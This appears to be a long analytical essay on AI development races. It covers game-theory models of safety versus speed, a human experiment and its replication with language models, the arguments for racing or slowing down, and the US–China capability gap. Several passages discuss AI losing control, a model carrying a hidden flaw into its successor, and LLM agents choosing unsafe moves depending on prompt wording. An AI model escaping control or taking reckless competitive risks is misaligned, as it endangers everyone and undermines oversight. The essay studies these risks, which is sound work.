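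The winner's safety is also the chance that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

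Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing. How safe it can be depends on what the runner-up would do:

1. The leader picks a safety level s. To overtake it, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − D.
2. If the runner-up wins in this way, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − D. Success is worth 1, so the runner-up can expect about s − D.
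3. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up gets 1 − e when that happens. It can expect s(1 − e).
4. The runner-up therefore gives up if s − D is no greater than s(1 − e). This simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

Under the paper's formula, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (D/e), or complete safety if that ratio is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain safety of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The runner-up could then catch up only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain safety of 0.4, and the risk is 60%. With enmity of 0.2, it can maintain complete safety, and the risk is zero.

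The three cases have the same technology and the same lead, and differ only in how bad each team thinks it would be if the other won. A team that believes its rival would use AI to dominate it will take greater risks to prevent that, and will force its rival to take greater risks too. Believing that a rival has bad intentions is therefore dangerous whether or not the belief is true.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the derivation depends on the runner-up's. The leader would rather win whatever its own enmity, because it can win with higher safety than the runner-up could. The more the runner-up fears the leader's victory, the less cautious the leader can be. A leader who wants time for safety work therefore has good reason to seem less threatening, for example by promising to share the benefits. Since only the ratio of the lead (D) to the runner-up's enmity (e)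 matters, halving that enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead.

However, the model counts only AI disasters as failures. If a tyrant won the race and used a perfectly controlled AI to oppress everyone else, the model would count that as a success. A runner-up that fears such a winner may be right to take risks, and persuading it to relax would then be a mistake. The formula shows how much distrust reduces safety, but not whether a particular rival deserves to be trusted.

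### More teams, and more information about them

In most versions of the model, the risk rises with the number of teams. It also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with enmity of 1, in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

| What teams know about capability | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
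| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows nothing about its position has to choose a middling level of safety, but when all teams can see each other's capabilities, those that are nearly level compete by cutting safety. Openness can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability if enmity is low and capability matters little. They also concede that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. When teams know only their own capability and it matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can lower the risk, because a team with little capability, the kind that gambles, is then less likely to win.

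*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022; published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2024) found that the warning against openness depends on an extreme assumption. The original model assumes that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. The paper's model includes luck, so a small advantage only improves a team's chances. If information is open, teams that discover they are close race harder, while teams that discover they are far apart relax. When luck matters enough, the second effect is stronger, and openness makes the race safer. Luck matters in AI research because nobody knows in advance which approach will work.

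They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a losing team's unsafe system can do harm too, the race becomes more dangerous, because teams that are behind tend to be the least careful and each team can leave some of the safety work to the others.

The original model has further limits. Its race happens only once, so teams can't respond to a rival's earlier choices or build a reputation. It assumes that safety work only slows a team down, although customers don't want an AI that deceives them and some safety work improves the product. Capability, safety and enmity also have no obvious real-world units, so an 80% risk in the model is not an estimate of the risk from any actual race. The effect of enmity holds up best when the model's assumptions change. Emery and colleagues found that enmity raises the danger whatever the teams know, and most of all when small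 advantages are decisive.

### Races in which rivals can respond

Real developers can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

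If this risk is low, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because each would gain by racing. If it is very high, all-out racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these levels, both racing and pacing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the assurance game.

One of their numerical examples falls in this middle range. For two firms that are level, pacing together permanently is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, and racing together is worth about 0.345. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The failed attempt at restraint lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but a firm that was sure its rival would race would still not try it.

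In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead if its rival sees its progress only after a delay. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if the delay is short. This is a problem for American developers, which keep their strongest models in house for some time. Openness helps in this model because firms meet repeatedly and can use information to catch cheating and respond. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where openness did harm, teams choose once and can use information only to see how close the race is.

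Developers have ordinary incentives to go too fast even when no rival lies. Gan (2026) distinguishes two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. First, a developer that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it creates, because a catastrophe would also hurt its rivals. Second, speeding up improves its chances of winning customers from them. In Gan's main case, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A common limit on the computing power they use for research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

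These figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the developers choose to race at the assumed speed. The more useful result is that if one developer adopts the slower pace on its own, its rivals slow down only partway, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

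Firms can race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task) even when each expects that reaching it would leave the firm worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, the industry as a whole spends more of its resources on speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race despite the expected loss.

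A leader might instead give its rival a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. Nuclear powers made a similar offer in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sharing civilian technology with countries that gave up the bomb. Cash payments work less well. Once the laggard has fallen far enough behind, it can no longer threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard can foresee this. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to make the threat credible. When the prize is large, however, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

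### What people did in a simulated race

These models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do. It paired participants recruited online and told each to act as a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 of them. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5 steps and also earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

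If the winner had made unsafe choices, they could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race, a risk the losers did not face. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk.

These rules make the game similar to the ones above. The next table shows a player's expected payoff if both players picked either Safe or Unsafe and stuck to it for the whole race. It also shows how confident a player would need to be that the opponent had picked Safe before Safe became the better choice, and how often participants chose Unsafe.

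| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Confidence needed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | Safe never pays | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3% | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60%, this is an assurance game with a threshold close to 2/3. At 90%, Safe should have been far more attractive, yet people chose Unsafe just as often. The comparison is rough because players could switch between rounds. A player who chose Unsafe once and Safe afterwards could finish half a step ahead of an opponent who always chose Safe, at little risk. But that kind of cheating takes only one Unsafe choice, and most choices were Unsafe.

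Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted.

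The clearest of the other patterns was that participants copied their opponents. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so, after controlling for the participant's own last choice and position in the race. Participants who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point in the opposite direction.

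The researchers found these patterns only by exploring the data, so other researchers need to repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The study also doesn't show that one player's Unsafe choice caused the other's, because both choices depended on everything that had happened in the race so far. Still, people in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also treat their partners as their partners treated them, so the copying is probably a general human habit rather than one specific to races.

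### The same race played by language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the two-player race with language models in place of people (*Humans Are More Diverse*). In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People had chosen it 56% of the time. Individual people varied much more than separate runs of the same model.

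Some models responded to the stakes more strongly than people had. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. But small changes to the instructions could matter more than everything else. Telling a model to play a company executive with a large appetite for risk, instead of a very cautious one, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

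A choice of Safe doesn't prove that a model understood the game, either. When Pham and colleagues examined one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, more closely, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not test the seven models in the main comparison this way. Their results are weak evidence of how a company's managers would behave, but they matter if companies or governments ever let AI agents make competitive decisions, because the wording of an instruction could determine how much risk an agent takes.

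### From £2 to companies and states

The experiment with people is a limited guide to how real developers behave. A participant who lost £2 had no employees, shareholders or regulators to answer to. The players were anonymous and could not talk to each other, while rival developers can negotiate, publish joint statements and hire each other's staff. The race was over in minutes, so nobody had time to commission a risk assessment or build a reputation. States differ even more from the participants, since they decide through ministries and armies and may value security above any amount of profit.

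Another difference is that a reckless winner in the experiment harmed only itself, while a company that loses control of a powerful AI could harm everyone. By Gan's reasoning, this should make real developers less careful, because each bears only part of the danger it creates. But someone who fears a catastrophe has far more reason to be careful than someone who might lose a £2 prize.

So the percentages do not apply to real AI developers. The tendency to answer recklessness with recklessness is more likely to apply, because some developers have already written something similar into their policies, as OpenAI did with its clause about rivals.

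## The argument for full speed, premise by premise

If some rivals will race whatever anyone else does, a careful developer may decide that racing is the responsible choice. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Some rivals will build advanced AI without restraint, whatever they promise.
2. If careful developers slow down, careless ones will take the lead.
3. A careless or hostile leader is worse than a careful one in a hurry.
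4. No rule can bind the cheats in time.

The conclusion is that careful developers should go at full speed.

The argument requires only one capable rival to cheat. People who consider AI very dangerous can also accept it, since they have even more reason to care who builds AI first. They can admit that hurrying makes an accident more likely and still prefer that risk to a reckless rival's victory.

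### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years. He thought a lead of only months might then decide a military contest, and he did not want China's Communist Party to have that lead. He also took loss of control seriously, and wanted a long American lead partly so that the United States could use some of that time to work on safety.

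The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", made dominance over China a national goal. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an essay by two law professors on the legal site Lawfare, quotes the plan's claim that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who came close to stating the third premise when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI more widely, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

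The argument came up again in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that there could be some guardrails but said critics were raising "things that won't happen". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump then called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world.

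Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, put more weight on competition with China. He opposed a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). In the same remarks he said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." These positions are hard to reconcile, because China would gain as much ground from a voluntary six-month stop by all the leading American developers as from a six-month moratorium. Perhaps Johnson expects any voluntary slowdown to be short, or does not expect one at all.

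David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, also told the companies to go ahead and slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he refused them an exemption from antitrust law and opposed a government approval process. He argued that market pressure and the threat of lawsuits over harmful products already discipline them. Someone who believed that a slowdown would hand the lead to a reckless rival would be unlikely to invite one. Sacks seems less worried about the danger itself, and told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

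Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America "must win the global AI competition". In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also defends open models and says he wants the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology. Garekar reports that Huang considers the risks of AI overblown. Nvidia sells more chips when everyone builds faster, which is a reason to look for other evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

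Aschenbrenner feared both China and the technology. Huang, Sacks and Trump doubt the dangers, and Trump also wants to beat China. Someone who doubts the dangers barely needs the four premises, because if advanced AI carries little risk, there is little reason to slow down even when every rival is honest. Someone who fears both has to show that the extra risk from hurrying is worth taking. An alarming new test result should make the doubter more cautious, but it might make someone who fears both race harder, since a more dangerous technology is also a more powerful weapon.

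People can oppose a moratorium without supporting full speed. In *AIPolitics 29*, Saunders (2026) notes that Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, ruled out a moratorium and asked for a much bigger federal role in the same interview. The White House has imposed delays itself. According to Garekar, it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks in June because it feared people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards.

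### Cheats abroad and rules at home

Several developers have dropped or avoided burdensome promises, which gives some support to the premise that certain rivals will not restrain themselves. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back, so the most defensible version of the premise is that at least one capable developer will race unless something stops it.

House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a reason to think that rules will come too late. On 29 September, after AI executives had signed the White House accord, he said that Congress had found it hard to agree and that much of what its working groups wrote in 2024 was already obsolete (Johnson, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and commits the companies to internal controls and to internal and external review. Earlier that month, Johnson had complained that the companies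 themselves could not agree on what the guardrails should be (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026).

The June ban is a counterexample. Officials used existing export-control law and did not have to wait for Congress. The US government can therefore bind the leading developers quickly when it wants to, since all of them are American or American-owned. A careful American company that fears a careless American rival has good reason to want a domestic rule, whatever China does.

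The claim is much stronger for Chinese developers, because Washington cannot give them orders. Any rule that binds them would depend on the US and Chinese governments being able to check what the other is doing, since each expects the other to cheat.

### How long the lead is

Most estimates put Chinese models between three and nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026.

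In May, CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. It based this on nine benchmarks, including two with questions that developers could not have trained on. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came top in a comparison of how well models build the visible parts of websites. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that it had "all but erased" the American lead. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3's successor was 93 days behind in early December. But the gap may be about to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect.

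Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These figures are consistent with a lead of several months. If the best score rises by one point a month, for example, a model three points behind is three months behind. Months are the more useful measure here because the argument for full speed is about who reaches a given capability first.

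Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the time gap between Chinese and American models. Developers release models only every few weeks or months, so a new Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three solutions. Analysts can count from the last American model that scored lower, which makes the gap look longer, or from the first that scored higher, which makes it look shorter. They can also draw a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines, which scaling01 prefers. The choice of tests also affects the estimate. For example, CAISI based its preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

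The effect of a delay depends on the length of the American lead over Chinese developers, which is 93 days on one estimate and eight months on another. Anthropic is holding back the release of its latest model for six weeks, which is 45% of the shorter lead but only 17% of the longer one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, the company also now waits 14 days before using a new model internally to help build the next, which is 15% of the shorter lead and 6% of the longer one. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would leave the Americans three months behind on the shorter estimate and two months ahead on the longer one. The premise that slowing down hands over the lead is therefore false for short delays and may be true for a pause of six months.

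A short stop has been tried once recently. OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, as Parekh also reports. American models were still ahead in December, but this is weak evidence that a short stop preserves the lead, because other American developers carried on.

### How the lead leaks

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, because some of their progress comes from American work. Arbel and Tokson describe several ways this happens. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Sometimes a competitor only needs to learn that an idea works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but revealed little about how it had built it. DeepSeek had a model of the same kind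 four months later.

Distillation is a more direct form of copying. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model gains some of the stronger model's skill without the developer having to work out how to create it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had done this to its models on an industrial scale. Arbel and Tokson give the totals as more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also reach.

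If Anthropic is right, this is a clearer case of bad faith than any broken safety pledge, because whoever opened the accounts hid what they were doing. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) summarises a July podcast in which Sacks called such allegations unproven. He also pointed out that two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built products on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, so American developers benefit from Chinese work too. We also can't tell from the number of exchanges how many months of work they saved.

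China also gets access to the best AI chips despite US restrictions on their sale. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Not all of this is cheating, because a Chinese company can generally rent chips legally in, say, a Malaysian data centre if neither the owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China.

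It is hard to tell renting from smuggling in the case of Megaspeed, the biggest known customer in this trade. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since Washington began allowing their sale in December 2025.

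Moonshot AI may also have used banned chips. Chinese financing documents indicate that it rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them. Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

A developer with 50,000 smuggled chips can train just as fast after the Americans stop, but one that depends on copying them will soon run out of new things to copy. Suppose a follower is four months behind and keeps pace with the leader by copying, but could manage only 60% of that pace alone. If the leader pauses for six months, the follower catches up after four, then advances at 60% pace for the other two and ends up 1.2 months ahead. If it could have kept full pace without copying, it would have ended up two months ahead.

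In this example, copying helps the follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. A careless rival can take the lead only if it can do original research at the frontier, and companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can probably do some of this. Leakage therefore makes a slowdown less risky than the size of the lead suggests, but some risk remains.

### A race without a finish line

Leakage also makes speed less useful. If followers soon copy whatever the leader discovers, a leader that goes faster speeds up its followers too, including the careless ones. Arbel and Tokson conclude from this that the contest with China is not really a race. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but nobody can say what would end an AI race. Military technologies have usually spread to every country able to build them. Arbel and Tokson think a country could make its lead permanent only by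 conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation.

They find the commercial case for racing even weaker, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper or better model. They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. But those leads depend on expensive factories and manufacturing skill that is hard to write down, whereas an AI researcher can take a good idea to a new employer.

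Aschenbrenner would reply that a short lead can still be decisive if AI improves itself. Arbel and Tokson accept that it could be if the returns to self-improvement were exponential, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

To pull away, the leader needs each doubling of its AI's capability to take less time than the one before. Exponential growth would not be enough, because if both countries' AI doubles in capability every six months, a leader that is three months ahead always has about 1.4 times the follower's capability. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks and the fourth about three weeks. After a little over 11 months, the leader has doubled its capability four times, while the follower, on the same path three months behind, has not yet finished its second doubling. The leader is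 now more than four times as capable, although its lead is still three months.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate is a sign of acceleration, but it doesn't show that each gain will speed up the next. If Arbel and Tokson are right about chips and electricity, a bottleneck will appear that METR did not see. But nobody can yet rule out that gains will keep accelerating, so it would be rash to assume that a three-month lead is worthless.

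A short lead could also matter if one government alone found a serious weakness in the cryptography that protects its enemies' secrets. But Anthropic and OpenAI recently found weaknesses separately, which suggests the leader might not have such a discovery to itself for long.

### How much worse a bad leader would be

A rival's victory could be worse in two ways. A careless rival is more likely to lose control of its AI, while a hostile one may keep control and use its AI to dominate everyone else. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's warning about the second danger, that Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

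The first case is a careless rival. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if a careful developer leads and takes its time, 15% if a careful developer leads in a hurry, and 40% if a careless one leads. Suppose also that the careful developer has a 90% chance of leading if it goes at full speed. The total risk at full speed is then 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 40%, or 17.5%.

If slowing down raises the careless rival's chance of leading from 10% to 30%, the total risk is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%, or 15.5%, so slowing down is safer. If it raises the rival's chance to 40%, the total is 19%, and hurrying is safer. The two options are equally risky when the rival's chance of leading is about 36%. These figures are invented, but they show that someone can believe a careless leader would be far more dangerous and still be right to slow down.

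Now suppose the rival is hostile, and that full speed raises the total chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Full speed then has to make up for 10 percentage points of extra risk by making a hostile leader less likely. Let h be how bad a hostile leader would be compared with a catastrophe, so h is 0.5 if a hostile leader would be half as bad. If full speed cuts the chance of a hostile leader by d percentage points, it is worthwhile only if h × d is more than 10, so d must be more than 10/h.

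| How bad a hostile leader would be | How much full speed must cut the chance of one |
|---|---|
| Twice as bad as a catastrophe | More than 5 percentage points |
| Equally bad | More than 10 points |
| Half as bad | More than 20 points |
| A quarter as bad | More than 40 points |
| A tenth as bad | No cut is large enough |

If someone thinks that full speed would cut the chance of Chinese dominance from 25% to 10%, and that such dominance would be half as bad as human extinction, they should oppose full speed. The cut is 15 points, and according to the table it must be more than 20. Most people would probably consider extinction worse than foreign rule, since people can outlive a dictatorship. But an AI-equipped dictatorship might last indefinitely, and someone who expects that could reasonably set h close to 1.

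The 10% starting point is within the range of AI researchers' estimates. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) cites a survey of thousands of them, published in 2024, in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% to 10%, depending on the question's wording. The average was between 15% and 20%. Smith also quotes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But these estimates cover the whole risk, and the argument depends on how much of that risk comes from hurrying, which is much harder to estimate.

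Full speed is easier to justify for people who doubt the dangers of AI. If it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, it has to cut the chance of a hostile country leading in AI by only slightly more than that, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. Two people who agree completely about China can therefore still disagree about full speed because they estimate its dangers differently.

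### Fast enough or as fast as possible

Even if all four premises are true, they support staying ahead of careless rivals, which may not require full speed. A developer that is eight months ahead of such a rival can spend six weeks on safety and still lead by more than six months. Nobody knows the exact length of the lead, so keeping a margin would be sensible. But once the margin is large enough, extra speed adds risk and does little to keep the rival behind. Aschenbrenner's idea of spending part of the lead on safety fits the premises better than full speed.

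American developers are much closer in capability to one another than to their Chinese competitors, so any of them could lose its place at home by waiting a few weeks. But if Anthropic waits and OpenAI overtakes it, the world is worse off only if OpenAI is less careful. Each company may believe this of the other, and any developer that considers itself the careful one can use the same argument to justify racing.

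### The cost of waiting

Another argument for speed would apply even to an honest company with no rivals. If advanced AI will bring great benefits, every month of delay postpones them. Trump made an economic version of this argument when he warned against "killing the Golden Goose" (Dunya News, *Trump rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). The more serious version is about medicine. About 62 million people die every year, and AI might eventually find ways to prevent many of those deaths.

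If AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to roughly 62 million preventable deaths, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Counting each life equally, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The actual number of deaths caused by the delay would be lower, because new treatments need trials and no treatment prevents every death. Researchers could also keep using existing models to look for cures during a pause in training stronger ones.

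The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached very different answers about this trade-off in two papers. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that if humanity could spread through nearby galaxies, each second of delay could lose at least 100 trillion potential lives. But he concluded that anyone who cares about those lives should put safety before speed. Such a future could last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

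In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. They will all die without some medical breakthrough, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In a simple version of the calculation, people have about 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. Building it would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years.

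That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People can also build it later, when it may be safer. When Bostrom includes this option, the best course in many of his models is to move quickly until such a system is within reach, then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns, though, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Even if every developer kept its word, how long to wait would still depend largely on how fast safety research lowers the risk.

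## The argument that distrust is a reason to slow down

The argument for full speed applies distrust to a developer's rivals but not to the developer itself. People who want limits on everyone start from the same suspicion and drop that exception:

1. If developers act in bad faith, nobody can rely on their judgement of how much risk is acceptable.
2. This includes any developer that claims to be the careful one.
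3. The faster developers move, the less time anyone else has to detect an error or a lie.
4. An AI system that escapes control can harm everyone, whoever built it.

On this view, distrust is a reason to limit all developers and to have outsiders check them.

### The developer that claims to be careful

A developer profits from risks that fall mostly on other people, so its judgement would be suspect even if it never lied. Developers already judge themselves on important points. OpenAI decides whether it has met its own conditions for loosening its safeguards, and Anthropic decides whether to pause in cases its policy doesn't cover.

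Any developer can claim to be careful, and a reckless one has the most to gain from the claim. If each of the five leading American developers considers itself the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has long presented itself as more responsible than the other leading companies, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

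Developers may still differ in how much trust they deserve. Published promises alone are very little evidence that a developer is careful. Giving up six weeks of a short lead is some evidence, provided outsiders can check that the developer did so. A careful developer has good reason to welcome inspectors, because they could confirm claims that it cannot now prove.

Honest developers make mistakes too. Suppose a new kind of system is dangerous, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because when anyone can act alone, the least cautious judgement decides for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies it to the development of superintelligence. If one outside examiner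 also had to approve the system, and had an independent 10% chance of making the same mistake, the chance of it going ahead would fall to about 4%.

Examiners need time, however. Suppose they take 60 days to find a hidden flaw in a model that is helping to build its successor. If the developer takes 120 days to build the successor, the examiners find the flaw halfway through. If it takes 45 days, the developer finishes the successor 15 days before they find the flaw.

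Distrust is first a reason for outside checks, which need not slow developers down much if examiners work quickly. The case for limiting speed depends on how long the checks take and how much damage a missed problem could do.

### What a race between states assumes

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman consider distrust between states. They accept the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look rational, but argue that the same assumptions make it extremely dangerous.

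One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. AI would have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other. The other assumption is that states understand all this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue, without defending either assumption, that anyone who accepts both must also accept three dangers.

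The first danger is war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a strong reason to stop it, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could avoid this if China didn't realise what was coming, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres and their electricity use would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Spying adds to the problem, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

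The next danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Existing methods of control may not work on a much stronger system, and a sudden leap in capability leaves little time to develop new ones. A race makes this worse by drawing money and researchers away from safety. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the risk is higher if AI develops in the way the argument for racing requires.

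Finally, if Americans race to protect liberal democracy from China, they could destroy it at home, even if their government keeps control of superintelligence. The few people in charge of the system, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens that the state had over its enemies, so a coup would become much easier. A race also encourages governments to develop the system quickly and in secret.

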